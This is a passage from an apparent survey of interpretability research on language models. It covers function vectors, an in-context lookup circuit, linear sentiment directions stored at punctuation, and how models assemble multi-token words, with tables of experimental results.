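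6. Add the vector to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers.

The selected heads are the same for every task. A vector for antonyms differs from one for translation only in what these heads write.

The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and plurals. It counts only questions the model answers correctly after ten proper examples, so the figures show how much of that ability the vector restores.

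| Model | Scrambled examples | Scrambled, with vector | No examples | No examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The vector works much better when the prompt already has examples, even scrambled ones. Scrambled examples still show the format and the kind of answer expected, so the vector has less to supply.

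The effect also occurs outside lists with arrows. After prompts such as 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', the antonym vector made GPT-J produce the right antonym within five tokens in 46 to 68% of cases, compared with less than 3% without the vector. The vector for translating single words into French sometimes made the model continue the whole text in French.

The causal scoring in steps 3 and 4 is slow and may not be necessary. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) predicted each head's output from its average attention between pairs of tokens, then selected the heads whose outputs differed most from this prediction. The resulting vectors transferred tasks about as accurately as those from causal scoring.

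### What the vector represents

A function vector could work by raising the logits of plausible answers, such as every capital city, before later layers select one. It would then not need to represent a task. The logit lens gives this idea some support, since the vector for plurals promotes plural nouns and the vector for capitals promotes names of capitals.

To test whether function vectors work only by favouring certain output tokens, Todd and colleagues constructed new vectors that favour the same 100 tokens as the originals. On prompts without examples, the substitute for the antonym vector reached 4.8% accuracy, compared with 48.2% for the original. For capitals, the substitute reached 58.1%, compared with 83.2% for the original, so favouring the right kind of word may explain much of the effect on that task. Function vectors also had little effect when added in late layers, which suggests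 that they depend on further processing.

Another test was whether the vectors for simple tasks combine into vectors for more complex ones. Given "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", a model might have to copy the first or last country, or name its capital. If the choice of item and the transformation are separate parts of the vector, then

v(last, capital) = v(last, copy) + v(first, capital) − v(first, copy)

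The results for GPT-J were mixed. Here accuracy covers all questions, including those that the model gets wrong with examples.

| Task on the last item | Ten examples | Its own function vector | Combined vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Give the capitalized first letter | 75% | 76% | 95% |
| Put a verb in the past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Translate into French | 45% | 16% | 6% |
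| Give the antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |

The combined vector beat the task's own vector on seven of the eight tasks tested, though sometimes only slightly, and beat the examples on three. This is good evidence that selecting an item and transforming it are partly separate, at least for capitals and first letters.

These methods capture some tasks poorly even when a model can learn them from examples. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) tested GPT-J and Qwen3-4B on sentences such as "I do not call customer service often". Vectors for finding the negation word ("not") restored 80 to 90% of the models' performance. Vectors for finding the words it negates restored between 0 and 50%, even though the test included only sentences that the models had handled correctly with examples. Task vectors did better than function vectors here,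 possibly because a task vector replaces the residual stream and so erases earlier computation, while a function vector only adds to the stream.

### Function-vector heads and induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that induction heads play a major part in in-context learning generally, beyond literal copying. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored the heads for each type and took the top 2%. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and shared 5 to 15% in the other five.

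The two properties are still related. A typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90 to 95% of all heads in its model, so ablating induction heads can also remove some of the function-vector mechanism. The researchers therefore repeated each ablation while leaving the other group's top heads intact. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced accuracy only about as much as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still reduced it greatly.

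The comparison slightly favours function-vector heads, because the researchers chose them for their effect on tasks of this kind, and induction heads only for their attention pattern. But the researchers tested accuracy on different tasks from the ones they used to select heads.

The earlier work also measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters. In the smallest model, both kinds of head mattered about equally for learning from examples. During training, many induction heads became function-vector heads, but none did the reverse. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps the model learn the more complex one.

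### The same concept in another format

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) found that function vectors for the same concept were almost orthogonal between prompts that listed word pairs and prompts that asked multiple-choice questions. If a function vector represents the idea of an antonym, for example, it should be similar in both formats. The study tested seven concepts in Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, using English word pairs, pairs in French or Spanish, and English multiple-choice questions.

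They then looked for heads with more stable representations. For each head, they compared its outputs on every pair of prompts to see whether they were more alike when the prompts shared a concept, whatever their format. A *concept vector* is the sum of the outputs of the heads that scored highest on this test.

Most of these were not the heads that cause the behaviour. The top 20 heads on each list had between zero and four in common, depending on the model. The top 100 had between 6 and 39 in common, so the lists overlap more further down, where few heads have much causal effect. Patching from one format into another still pointed to the function-vector heads.

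The difference shows when researchers add the vectors to a new prompt. One prompt gave antonym examples, then translations into French, and ended with "salty →". Llama 3.1 70B favoured the French translation. The table shows which token's probability rose by the most percentage points when researchers added each antonym vector.

| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
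| English pairs | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| French pairs | "su", the start of a French antonym (+31) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The function vector thus represents something closer to "write an antonym in this format" than to the concept of an antonym. Across tasks, function vectors had larger effects when the formats matched. Concept vectors had weaker but more consistent effects, and did very little on prompts without examples. The models contain a more abstract representation of the concept, but it doesn't seem to be the main cause of their answers.

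### How single examples add up

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectured that a task vector is a weighted sum of contributions from the individual examples. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, tested this idea for function vectors, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. They computed a separate vector for each prompt, then blocked attention so that the last token could read only one example and the question. This gave a vector vᵢ for each example, which they used to fit

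function vector ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

The weights w depend on an example's position in the prompt and stay the same across a batch of prompts. The fitted vectors had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the real ones, where 1 means the same direction. They also had most of the real vectors' effect on prompts without examples.

However, the examples influence one another. If the task is to capitalize the first letter, "apple → Apple" is clear, while "Paris → Paris" could equally be copying. On prompts that mixed clear and ambiguous examples, the function-vector heads attended more to the clear ones, especially when the examples could attend to one another. On ordinary prompts with ten examples, attention between the examples shifted some of the heads' attention from the latest examples to earlier ones.

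Attention between examples could improve the function vector by changing how much weight each example gets or by changing what the heads copy from it. The researchers tested these possibilities separately by restoring either the queries and keys or the values from the normal run. Restoring the queries and keys, which set the weights, gave the most consistent benefit.

### A lookup circuit for labelled sentences

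Function vectors describe what reaches the last token, but not the whole route from the examples to the answer. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traces that route for a narrower task in Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. It is a recent preprint, so other groups have had little time to check it.

In this task, the examples give arbitrary labels to two classes of sentence, as in "The soup was cold → bar" and "We had a lovely evening → foo". After "I would not go back →", the right answer is "bar". This label already appears in the prompt, unlike "dry" in the antonym task, so the model can find it by looking up which label followed a similar sentence.

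Gao and Gao call the residual stream at each label a *slot*. It holds the label itself, which they call the value, and the class of the preceding sentence, which they call the key. (Unlike a binding ID, this key depends on the content.) In Qwen3-4B, the lookup works as follows:

1. About 20 *writer* heads in the middle layers attend from each label to its sentence and write the sentence's class into the slot.
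2. At the final arrow, two heads, 22.10 and 23.26, write a signal for the class of the new sentence.
3. About 90 *reader* heads in the upper layers attend from the arrow to the slots whose class matches, and copy their labels.
4. Later heads and MLPs turn the copied information into logits.

Two experiments separate the effect of the key from that of the value. One swaps "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt, and the other replaces one example's sentence with one from the other class. For the eight readers with the sharpest attention, the researchers patched the resulting keys or values at the label positions into the original run. The table gives the change in the *margin*, which is the log probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. At a margin of 1, the right label is about 2.7 times as likely as the wrong one.

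| Change to the prompt | Patching keys | Patching values |
|---|---|---|
| Labels exchanged | +0.56 | −2.16 |
| One sentence replaced by one of the other class | −0.55 | +0.10 |

The labels act mainly through the values and the sentences through the keys, as the account predicts. Replacing a sentence with another of the same class and length changed the margin by only 0.08.

The slots seem to depend on what the model already represents. For instance, the model never learned to sort words by their third letter, however many examples it saw, and such features were not linearly readable at the arrow. Writing a class signal by hand into the slots and the question raised accuracy on such tasks from 50% to 71%.

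### The gate and the brakes

Most text contains no labelled examples, so readers that always copied something would often make the model's predictions worse. Qwen3-4B ranked the right label first only about 20% of the time with one example per class, but 60 to 80% of the time with two and 96% with six. Gao and Gao explain this increase with a *gate*, a direction in the residual stream at the final arrow that signals whether any label in the prompt has appeared twice.

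Attention weights always add up to 1, so a head with nothing to copy still has to attend somewhere. These readers then attend to the first token of the prompt. When no label repeated, reader 29.11 gave that token 91% of its attention. Adding the gate direction lowered the first token's attention score relative to the matching slots, which shifted the readers' attention back to the labels.

The gate is less well understood than the slots. Sixteen heads that detect duplicate tokens supply about half of its signal, and the source of the other half is unknown. Only a quarter to a third of the gate's effect on Qwen's answer passes through the queries of the 20 readers tested. The gate is also weaker in Llama, which gave a label on 67% of prompts without repeats, compared with 10% for Qwen.

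A small transformer trained from scratch offers a clue to why the gate exists. When copying a label always helped, the model learned the same kind of lookup without a gate. A gate appeared only when the training data made copying unhelpful on prompts without repeated labels.

Another 24 heads act as *brakes*. They lower the logit of the most recent label, which other heads are copying, much as the negative heads do with names in the name task. Ablating them together raised the margin by 1.39, nearly tripling it, but left the model biased towards the most recent label. Ablating 20 readers lowered the margin by 0.74, while ablating 20 random heads from the same layers had almost no effect.

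### When a circuit is a population

To test the circuit as a whole, Gao and Gao kept only selected heads and the late MLPs at the final arrow, and replaced the outputs of all other heads there. A set of 79 heads preserved about 60% of the margin, ranging from about half to three quarters depending on the labels and the type of ablation. A larger set of 189 heads produced a margin more than twice the intact model's. They explain that the omitted heads, on balance, reduce the margin, and they call the circuit complete within the layers where the lookup takes place. But a circuit that produces a much larger margin than the model is not faithful to it. The test also left every other position unchanged, so it covers how the model reads the slots but not how it builds them.

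The circuit is unusual because hardly any of its 189 heads matter alone. The largest loss from ablating a single head was 0.14, although the researchers didn't run the full minimality test, which removes other heads first. The circuit's relative size is similar to the name circuit's, at 16% of Qwen3-4B's heads compared with 18% of GPT-2 small's.

The model needs many heads partly because each has a small output. No head directly adds more than 0.2 to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 needs at least seven heads. In practice, when the new sentence changed class, 14 heads supplied half of the direct change in the answer and 46 supplied 80%. But small outputs can't be the whole explanation. After the researchers removed 17 of the 20 main readers, multiplying the outputs of the other three by four recovered at most about half of the loss, and multiplying by eight made the model worse. The removed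 heads evidently contribute something that the remaining three lack.

Which heads belong to the circuit also depends on the labels. The researchers added 110 of the 189 heads only after testing meaningful labels, such as "animal" and "food", which many more heads can copy. These labels also activate the model's knowledge of what the words mean, and most of that knowledge's influence lies outside the circuit. When "animal" and "food" were swapped, the influences of label copying and word meaning nearly cancelled out in Qwen3-4B, leaving a margin of only 0.35.

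For these reasons, Gao and Gao describe the readers and brakes as populations and characterise them by the directions they read and write. Experiments on the mechanism are still possible, but a diagram with a few named heads can't represent it well. A list of heads made with one set of labels may leave out heads that matter with another, even when the lookup is the same.

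## How models represent sentiment and where they store it

A review that begins "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it" will probably go on to say something else negative. To continue it sensibly, a model has to keep track of its *sentiment*, meaning whether it is positive or negative. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues studied how GPT-2 and Pythia models do this and made two independent claims. The first is that a single direction in the residual stream represents sentiment, with positive at one end and negative at the other. The second is that the models collect sentiment at tokens with no sentiment of their own, such as commas, and read it from there when processing later tokens.

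### One direction, found five ways

The researchers filled the template "I thought this movie was [adjective], I [verb] it. Conclusion: This movie is" with either two positive or two negative words. They then used five methods to find a direction that separates positive from negative adjectives:

- The mean difference is the average positive vector minus the average negative one.
- Logistic regression trains a linear classifier and uses its weights as the direction.
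- K-means sorts the vectors into two clusters without knowing which adjectives are positive, then takes the line between the cluster centres.
- Principal component analysis takes the direction along which the vectors vary most, also without labels.
- *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) adjusts a direction until patching along it has the largest effect on the model's answer.

In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosine similarities between the five directions ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, compared with at most 0.02 for a random direction. The directions clearly have something in common, although the least similar pair is still about 43 degrees apart.

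The direction also picks out emotional words in ordinary text. GPT-4 judged the sentiment, in context, of the web-text tokens that lay furthest towards either end. Depending on the method, the direction agreed with GPT-4 on 78 to 89% of them. The direction also responds to context. In "You never fail", the vector at "fail" moves from the negative side to the positive side over several layers. Across 27 examples of negation, this switch happened in 78 to 100% of cases. MLPs may be responsible, since one neuron in layer 3 writes along the direction when "hesitate" follows a negation.

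These results show what someone can read from the direction, not what the model uses. The same is true of *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2* (2025), where a linear probe on GPT-2's final layer classified sentiment with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues therefore patched activations along the direction alone. If h is the residual stream in the current run, h′ the one from a text with the opposite sentiment, and d the direction (with length 1), the patched value is

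h + [(h′ − h) · d] d

Everything at right angles to d stays the same. The experiment tested Pythia-1.4B on template prompts with new adjectives and on phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of real film reviews with human ratings. The table gives the share of answers that switched between positive and negative after patching the best single layer.

| Method | Template | Real reviews |
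|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100% | 53.5% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Mean difference | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| K-means | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| Principal component analysis | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random direction | 0% | 0.6% |

A direction fitted to a few dozen adjectives thus affects how the model classifies real reviews. But the strong result on reviews depends on DAS, the only method that optimises the direction for its effect on the answer. Tigges and colleagues warn that DAS can overfit and can push activations into states that real text doesn't produce. Using two or three dimensions instead of one lowered its success on reviews to 49.0% and 39.4%, so the extra dimensions probably captured details of the template. Other dimensions could still matter for real reviews but not for the template.

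The researchers also removed the DAS direction from every token in every layer of Pythia-2.8B. On reviews that the model had classified correctly, accuracy fell from 100% to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 76% of its advantage over chance. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than 1%. The direction is therefore important for this task, though the model still did better than chance without it.

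### What one direction leaves out

Some of the remaining information may lie in other directions. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) finds emotion directions that are consistent across layers and datasets, but describes the representations as distributed and redundant. If sentiment is redundant in the same way, removing one direction leaves other copies the model can use.

The single direction may also be a coarse summary of several emotions. Tigges and colleagues suspected that their direction would split into more specific directions. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) later found representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports that they extracted 171 emotion vectors, which differ mainly in how positive and how intense the emotion is.

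Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, measured how much of a model's sentiment representation a single direction fails to capture. They described 221 events, such as a restaurant changing the time of a reservation, with a good and a bad outcome for each. They wrote each version in four tones and for four audiences, then subtracted the model's vector for the bad outcome from its vector for the good one. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, the average differences for different tones and audiences pointed in almost the same direction (median cosine 0.953 to 0.975).

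But for individual pairs of texts, this shared direction accounted for only 17 to 30% of the squared length of the difference. Removing 19% of the squared length, for example, leaves √0.81, or 90%, of the length. Much of this remainder could come from the wording of each event, which cancels out in the averages, but part of it varied systematically with tone and audience. When the researchers steered Llama along the tone components of the remainder, the steered text matched the intended tone better in 92.8% of blind comparisons and kept the requested sentiment 98.7% of the time. The remainder seems to affect how the model expresses a sentiment more than whether that sentiment is positive or negative. This is a good reason not to treat the shared direction as the whole representation, but it does little to weaken the claim that the direction separates positive from negative.

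A model could represent sentiment with one direction that has positive and negative ends, or with separate directions for positive and negative. Tigges and colleagues point out that the two descriptions can be equivalent. They found a direction x that separates emotional words from neutral ones. If y is the sentiment direction, then x + y represents positive sentiment and x − y represents negative sentiment, and those two directions in turn determine x and y.

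In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) reports that three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters process negative and positive sentiment at different layers. Venkatesh patched activations from sentences such as "I just got rejected from my dream PhD program today" into a neutral sentence about an email. The layer with the largest effect was typically 14 to 27% of the way through the model for bad news and 53 to 66% for good news. This is compatible with the model representing sentiment along a single direction, because it could write along that direction earlier for some words than for others.

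The result is also uncertain. Most of the "negative" words in the study's measure are neutral, such as "okay" and "noted". The description of the patching procedure also doesn't specify a token position. If the residual stream was copied at every position, the patch would reproduce the original run from any layer, so no layer should stand out.

Steering experiments are easier to repeat, and they broadly support the causal part of the claim. Adding increasingly negative multiples of the direction to GPT-2 small gradually turned its continuation of a positive review negative, and the text stayed fairly coherent. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering shifted internal emotion activations in the expected direction in all nine models tested, including GPT-2, though the sizes of the shifts are not comparable across models. In *Latent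 Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), steering towards joy kept the text fluent, but steering towards anger produced mostly garbled profanity. Such an effect shows that a direction influences the output, but it is poor evidence of how the model uses that direction on ordinary text.

### A review sentence in GPT-2 small

The second claim came out of a search for the circuit behind the film template. The simplest circuit would read the emotional words directly from the end of the prompt. Using path patching, Tigges and colleagues found nine heads in GPT-2 small that do this but also use a second route. On "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it. Conclusion: This movie is", they work as follows:

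1. At the second "movie", heads 6.4, 7.1 and 7.5 attend back to "horrible" and "hated" and write the negative sentiment there.
2. At the final "is", heads 9.2, 10.1, 10.4 and 11.9 attend to "horrible" and "hated" directly.
3. Also at "is", heads 8.5 and 9.10 attend mainly to the second "movie" and read the sentiment stored there. Head 9.2 reads it too.
4. Together, the heads at "is" make a negative word such as "terrible" more likely than a positive one such as "great".

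The word "movie" has no sentiment of its own, so the sentiment stored there must come from earlier tokens. The researchers call this pattern, in which a model collects information at an intermediate token and reads it there later, the *summarization motif*. In the circuits above, models also gathered gender information at "is" and the class of a sentence at its label.

The second route has little effect in this short prompt. Patching what heads 7.1 and 7.5 pass to heads 8.5 and 9.2 changed the logit difference by only 7% and 4%, respectively. Most of the circuit's effect came from the words "horrible" and "hated". Patching the circuit at those two words reversed 97% of the answers and lowered the logit difference by 75%. Patching only along the sentiment direction reversed 58.3% and lowered the logit difference by 54.8%. So even in this circuit, the direction carries most, but not all, of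 the relevant information.

### Testing what the commas hold

A full stop is a natural place to store information about a sentence. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) explains that it is the first position where a model that processes text from left to right has access to the whole sentence. A comma has the same advantage for the phrase before it.

Tigges and colleagues studied how sentiment is stored at punctuation using a harder task in Pythia-2.8B, the smallest of the models that could do it. A typical prompt starts with "John hates parties, and avoids them whenever possible", and the next sentence gives Mary the opposite attitude. Both then receive an invitation to a gala, and the prompt ends with "John feels very". The answer should be "nervous", not "excited", so the model has to keep John's attitude separate from Mary's.

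Several heads attend from the last "John" and from "feels" to the comma after "John hates parties". Other heads then attend from the end of the prompt to "John" and "feels". Some heads, such as 12.2 and 14.4, do both at different positions. The sentiment thus seems to move from the comma to "John" and "feels", and then to the end of the prompt.

A head may attend to a comma for reasons unrelated to sentiment, so the researchers tested whether the model needs the sentiment carried by commas. They replaced the value vectors at the commas with those from prompts with the opposite attitudes. Value vectors hold what heads copy from a position. The researchers also fixed the attention weights so that the model couldn't respond to a changed comma by attending elsewhere.

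| What they patched | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Phrases and commas | −75% |
| Phrases only, with the original commas | −38% |
| Commas only, with the original phrases | −37% |

In this test, changing the commas affected the model about as much as changing all the words before them, so the model was not reading only the emotional words.

The template always has a comma right after the important phrase, but real reviews are less regular. The researchers therefore went back to the film reviews that Pythia-2.8B had classified correctly, kept those with at least one comma, and removed information only at the commas. The last column again uses 50% as the baseline for guessing.

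| What they removed | Fall in logit difference | Accuracy afterwards | Above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sentiment direction at every token | 71% | 62% | 76% |
| The sentiment direction at commas | 18% | 82% | 36% |
| Everything specific to each comma (mean ablation) | 17% | 81% | 38% |

Removing only the sentiment direction from the activations at the commas hurt performance about as much as replacing those activations entirely with an average. So for this task, most of what the model uses from the commas seems to lie along that direction.

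Tigges and colleagues conclude that nearly half of the direction's contribution to accuracy passes through commas (36 out of 76). By logit difference, the share is only about a quarter (18 out of 71). Accuracy changes only when the model's answer changes, so it can exaggerate small effects on reviews that the model was already unsure about. Both shares are substantial for a token that carries no sentiment itself.

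### The effect of distance

Storing sentiment should be more useful when the answer comes long after the emotional words. To test this, the researchers used stories with a full stop after each attitude ("John loves parties.") and added irrelevant text, such as a description of John's hat. They patched either the full stops or the phrases before them, then divided the effect of patching the full stops by the effect of patching the phrases.

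| Irrelevant tokens after each attitude | Effect of full stops ÷ effect of phrases |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

With no irrelevant text, the full stops had less than a third of the phrases' effect, but with 22 tokens of it, they had 15% more effect than the phrases. The ratio alone doesn't show whether the model reads more from the full stops or just less from the phrases. The ratio with no irrelevant text is also much lower than in the earlier experiment, where commas and phrases had almost equal effects, so the importance of punctuation depends on wording as well as distance.

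### Punctuation in other models and tasks

Tigges and colleagues suggest that this kind of storage may become more important as models handle longer texts. However, they tested models only up to 2.8 billion parameters, and later tests of punctuation mostly concern information other than sentiment.

In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model to answer questions such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They zeroed either the full stops and question marks or everything else, one layer at a time. In GPT-2, the punctuation was both necessary and sufficient for good performance in five of 12 layers. The same was true in only one of DeepSeek's 24 layers and in none of Gemma's, although punctuation was sufficient in three Gemma layers.

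In GPT-2's last five layers, the question mark alone was enough. This result is weaker than it looks because the question mark comes at the end of the prompt, where the model would gather information for its answer anyway.

A cleaner test replaced the activation at the first full stop, for example after "Dave is nice", with the one from "Ben is purple". The model then had to answer whether Ben was purple. In DeepSeek, the share of answers that followed the replacement rose from about 20% to about 60% at layer 4, then fell. GPT-2's results also peaked at layer 4, while the replacement had little effect on Gemma. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the length of text each model can handle, which is shortest in GPT-2 and longest in Gemma. If so, the trend is the opposite of what Tigges and colleagues expected. But the three fine-tuned models also differ in design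 and training, so they can't establish a trend either way.

*LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) found that punctuation and words such as "the" carry a lot of information about their context. Deleting these tokens from prompts lowered scores on MMLU and on BABILong-4k, a test of reasoning over long texts. However, deleting a comma also makes a sentence less natural and can change its meaning, so the lower scores are weak evidence that the model had stored information in those tokens.

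Storage at punctuation also seems to depend on the task. In Oh and Demberg's box swaps, patching the full stop had only a limited effect. A general attitude may be easier to condense into one token than the contents of several boxes. None of these later studies repeated the comma experiments on sentiment in a larger model, so it is still unknown whether larger models also store sentiment at commas.

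## How models get from tokens to words and letters

Most prompts in the studies above use names and other words that are single tokens, which keeps positions lined up for patching. Ordinary text also includes words that span several tokens, because a typical tokenizer keeps frequent words whole and splits rarer ones into common strings of letters. For example, a model may receive "unhappiness" as "un", "h" and "appiness". These pieces often don't match units of meaning. The model also gets no direct information about a token's letters, because each token reaches it as an ID number that doesn't encode spelling.

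Models nevertheless handle split words well, so they must combine the pieces somewhere. Researchers call this *detokenization*. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term for the way a model's first layers turn split or compound words into a representation of their meaning. It describes neurons that respond to "Libertarian", which the tokenizer split into "Libert" and "arian". Lad and colleagues (2024) proposed that detokenization is the first stage of inference in language models and produces the units that later stages work on.

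### Whole words at the last token

Since attention can't look ahead, the last piece of a word is the first place where a model can recognise the whole word. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested for this recognition, mainly in Llama2-7B. They compared real words with nonwords made by shuffling the pieces of real words while keeping typical endings such as "ing" at the end. In the middle layers, a simple classifier reading the vector at the last piece told the two apart with up to 89% accuracy. At the second-to-last piece it reached only 61%, so the signal appears mainly once the word is complete.

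They then split words that normally have a token of their own, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and checked whether the vector at "ts" came to resemble the embedding of "cats". They used a version of the logit lens that compares the vector with the input embeddings, to find which word the model had just read rather than which one it would predict next. At layer 15, the closest embedding was that of the original word in more than 80% of cases. When typos caused the split, the figure was about 40%.

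Most long or rare words have no single token to compare against. For these, the researchers inserted the vector from the last piece in place of X in the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)". With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model reproduced every piece of the word correctly in up to 64% of cases. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector worked. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model may not have these words in its *inner lexicon*, a store of known words that goes beyond the tokenizer's vocabulary. The prompt may also be an imperfect way to read the vector. A success shows that the last position contains enough information to identify the word, but a vector that only listed the pieces would also pass the test.

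An experiment gives better evidence that the model can use these vectors as words. The researchers turned them into new vocabulary entries, so words that had taken several tokens took only one. They trained a small adjustment to the new entries and left the rest of the model unchanged. On Wikipedia text, the model then predicted 51.9% of tokens correctly, compared with 52.2% before. Entries made by averaging the embeddings of a word's original tokens gave only 47.3%.

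Information about a word's earlier pieces seems to fade as the word forms at its last piece. Kaplan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Feucht and colleagues, which found that models lose information about the preceding tokens at the end of split words and multi-word names, but not at single-token words, an effect called *token erasure*. Attention in Llama2-7B declines similarly. In the first two or three layers, the second piece of a word attends strongly to the first, more than a single-token word attends to the word before it. This attention then falls by up to about 90%, to below the level for single-token words. But the model could still write out the earlier pieces in the repetition test, perhaps by working back from the word, so they can't be lost altogether.

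### What GPT-2's weights show

These results come from running a model on chosen words. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, instead analysed the weights of GPT-2 small's first attention layer without running the model at all. This is possible because the input to that layer is just the token's embedding e plus an embedding p for its position. Leaving aside the scaling by LayerNorm, which the researchers included, a head at position i gives an earlier position j the score

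score(i, j) = (eᵢ + pᵢ) · W · (eⱼ + pⱼ) + b · (eⱼ + pⱼ)

W combines the head's query and key matrices, and b comes from the constant part of its queries. Multiplying this out gives six terms. One of them, eᵢ · W · eⱼ, depends only on which two tokens are involved, so the researchers could calculate it for every pair in the vocabulary.

In head 0.7, this term often matches a word's ending with its beginning. For the ending "iens", the two highest-scoring tokens out of 50,257 were " sap" and "Al", which give "sapiens" and "Aliens". For " Jackson", the highest were " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael". Head 0.7 scored 0.88 (chance is 0.5) on a measure of how well the term picks out the tokens that most often come before a given token in web text. Head 0.1 scored 0.40 because it favours another copy of the same token, which fits its role as a duplicate-token head in the name circuit.

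The two terms that depend only on position make the heads favour nearby tokens. One rises steadily towards the current position, the other rises and falls like a wave, and their sum is highest close to the current token. Combined with the token term, they make the heads attend to nearby tokens that are likely to belong to the same word.

The analysis explains where the heads attend but not what they copy or what the MLPs do with it. A single-token word has no earlier pieces to collect, so the model also seems to need a way to reduce that word's attention to the token before it, but Kamoda and colleagues did not find one.

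### How Llama 2 assembles a word

Busigin and Pinter (2026) traced both steps with activation patching in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*. They split single-token words in two and measured success by the cosine similarity between the vector at the last piece and the vector for the intact word, two layers before the end of the model. Higher similarity went with more similar predictions. Llama2-7B's most likely next token was the same as for the intact word 78% of the time in the fifth of splits with the highest similarity, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth.

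The researchers paired splits that work with splits that fail. In one set of pairs, the last piece is the same, as in "po" + "or", which works, and "err" + "or", which fails, so any difference between the two runs has to come from the first piece, through attention. Copying the attention output of layer 1 from the successful run into the failed one moved the vector's similarity to "poor" 53% of the way to its level in the successful run. The same experiment on ordinary word pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat" had about an eighth of the effect, so this transfer matters much more within words than between them.

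In the other set, the first piece is the same, as in "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od". Here attention has nearly the same information to copy in both runs, and patching its output closed only 1% of the gap. Patching the output of the layer 1 MLP closed 53%. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention brings in information about the first piece and the MLP combines it with the last one. The evidence for the MLP's role is slightly weaker, because its output in the successful run also contains information about "lder" alone, which could account for some of the 53%.

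Three heads in layer 1 accounted for most of attention's effect. Their outputs had an average cosine similarity of only 0.053 with the embedding of the whole word, so they contribute to the word's representation but don't produce all of it.

Longer words need a few more layers. The last position had most of the necessary information by layer 2 for two-piece words and by layer 6 for six-piece words. The middle pieces help by passing on information about the first. Corrupting this information at all the middle positions of five-piece words reduced the similarity at the last piece by up to 21%.

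The process can fail when the last piece looks like the start of another word. Llama2-7B processed "ad" + "vanced" almost exactly like "advanced" and predicted continuations such as "technology". After "advance" + "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", which would turn the "d" into "draft" or "diet". Similarly, "sh" + "own" worked but "show" + "n" did not. The vector at the last piece indicates early on whether a split will fail. A single direction at layer 2 ranked a successful split above a failed one 94% of the time for isolated words and 97% in natural text, though these figures exclude the middle 60% of cases, which made the task easier.

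The same division of labour appeared in all twelve models tested, but the number of layers varied. For two-piece words, models with *rotary* position encoding, which builds relative distance into the comparison of queries and keys, completed most of the process within one to three layers. Models like GPT-2, which add a learned vector for each absolute position, needed five to ten. In GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL, patching the whole residual stream after layer 1 closed only 2.3% of the gap. GPT-2 small was not tested, but if it behaves like the larger GPT-2 models, the weight analysis of its first layer covers only the beginning of the process.

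Each of these words has its own token, and the researchers split the words artificially. The method can't test rare words and names that the tokenizer always splits, because they have no single-token version to compare with.

### Looked up or composed

A model could recognise "eating" by looking up the whole word in memory, or by building its meaning from "eat" and "ing" with a general rule. Kaplan and colleagues favour the first explanation. They propose that attention gathers the pieces and the MLPs then retrieve the word, because the MLPs' outputs often matched the whole word a few layers before the residual stream did.

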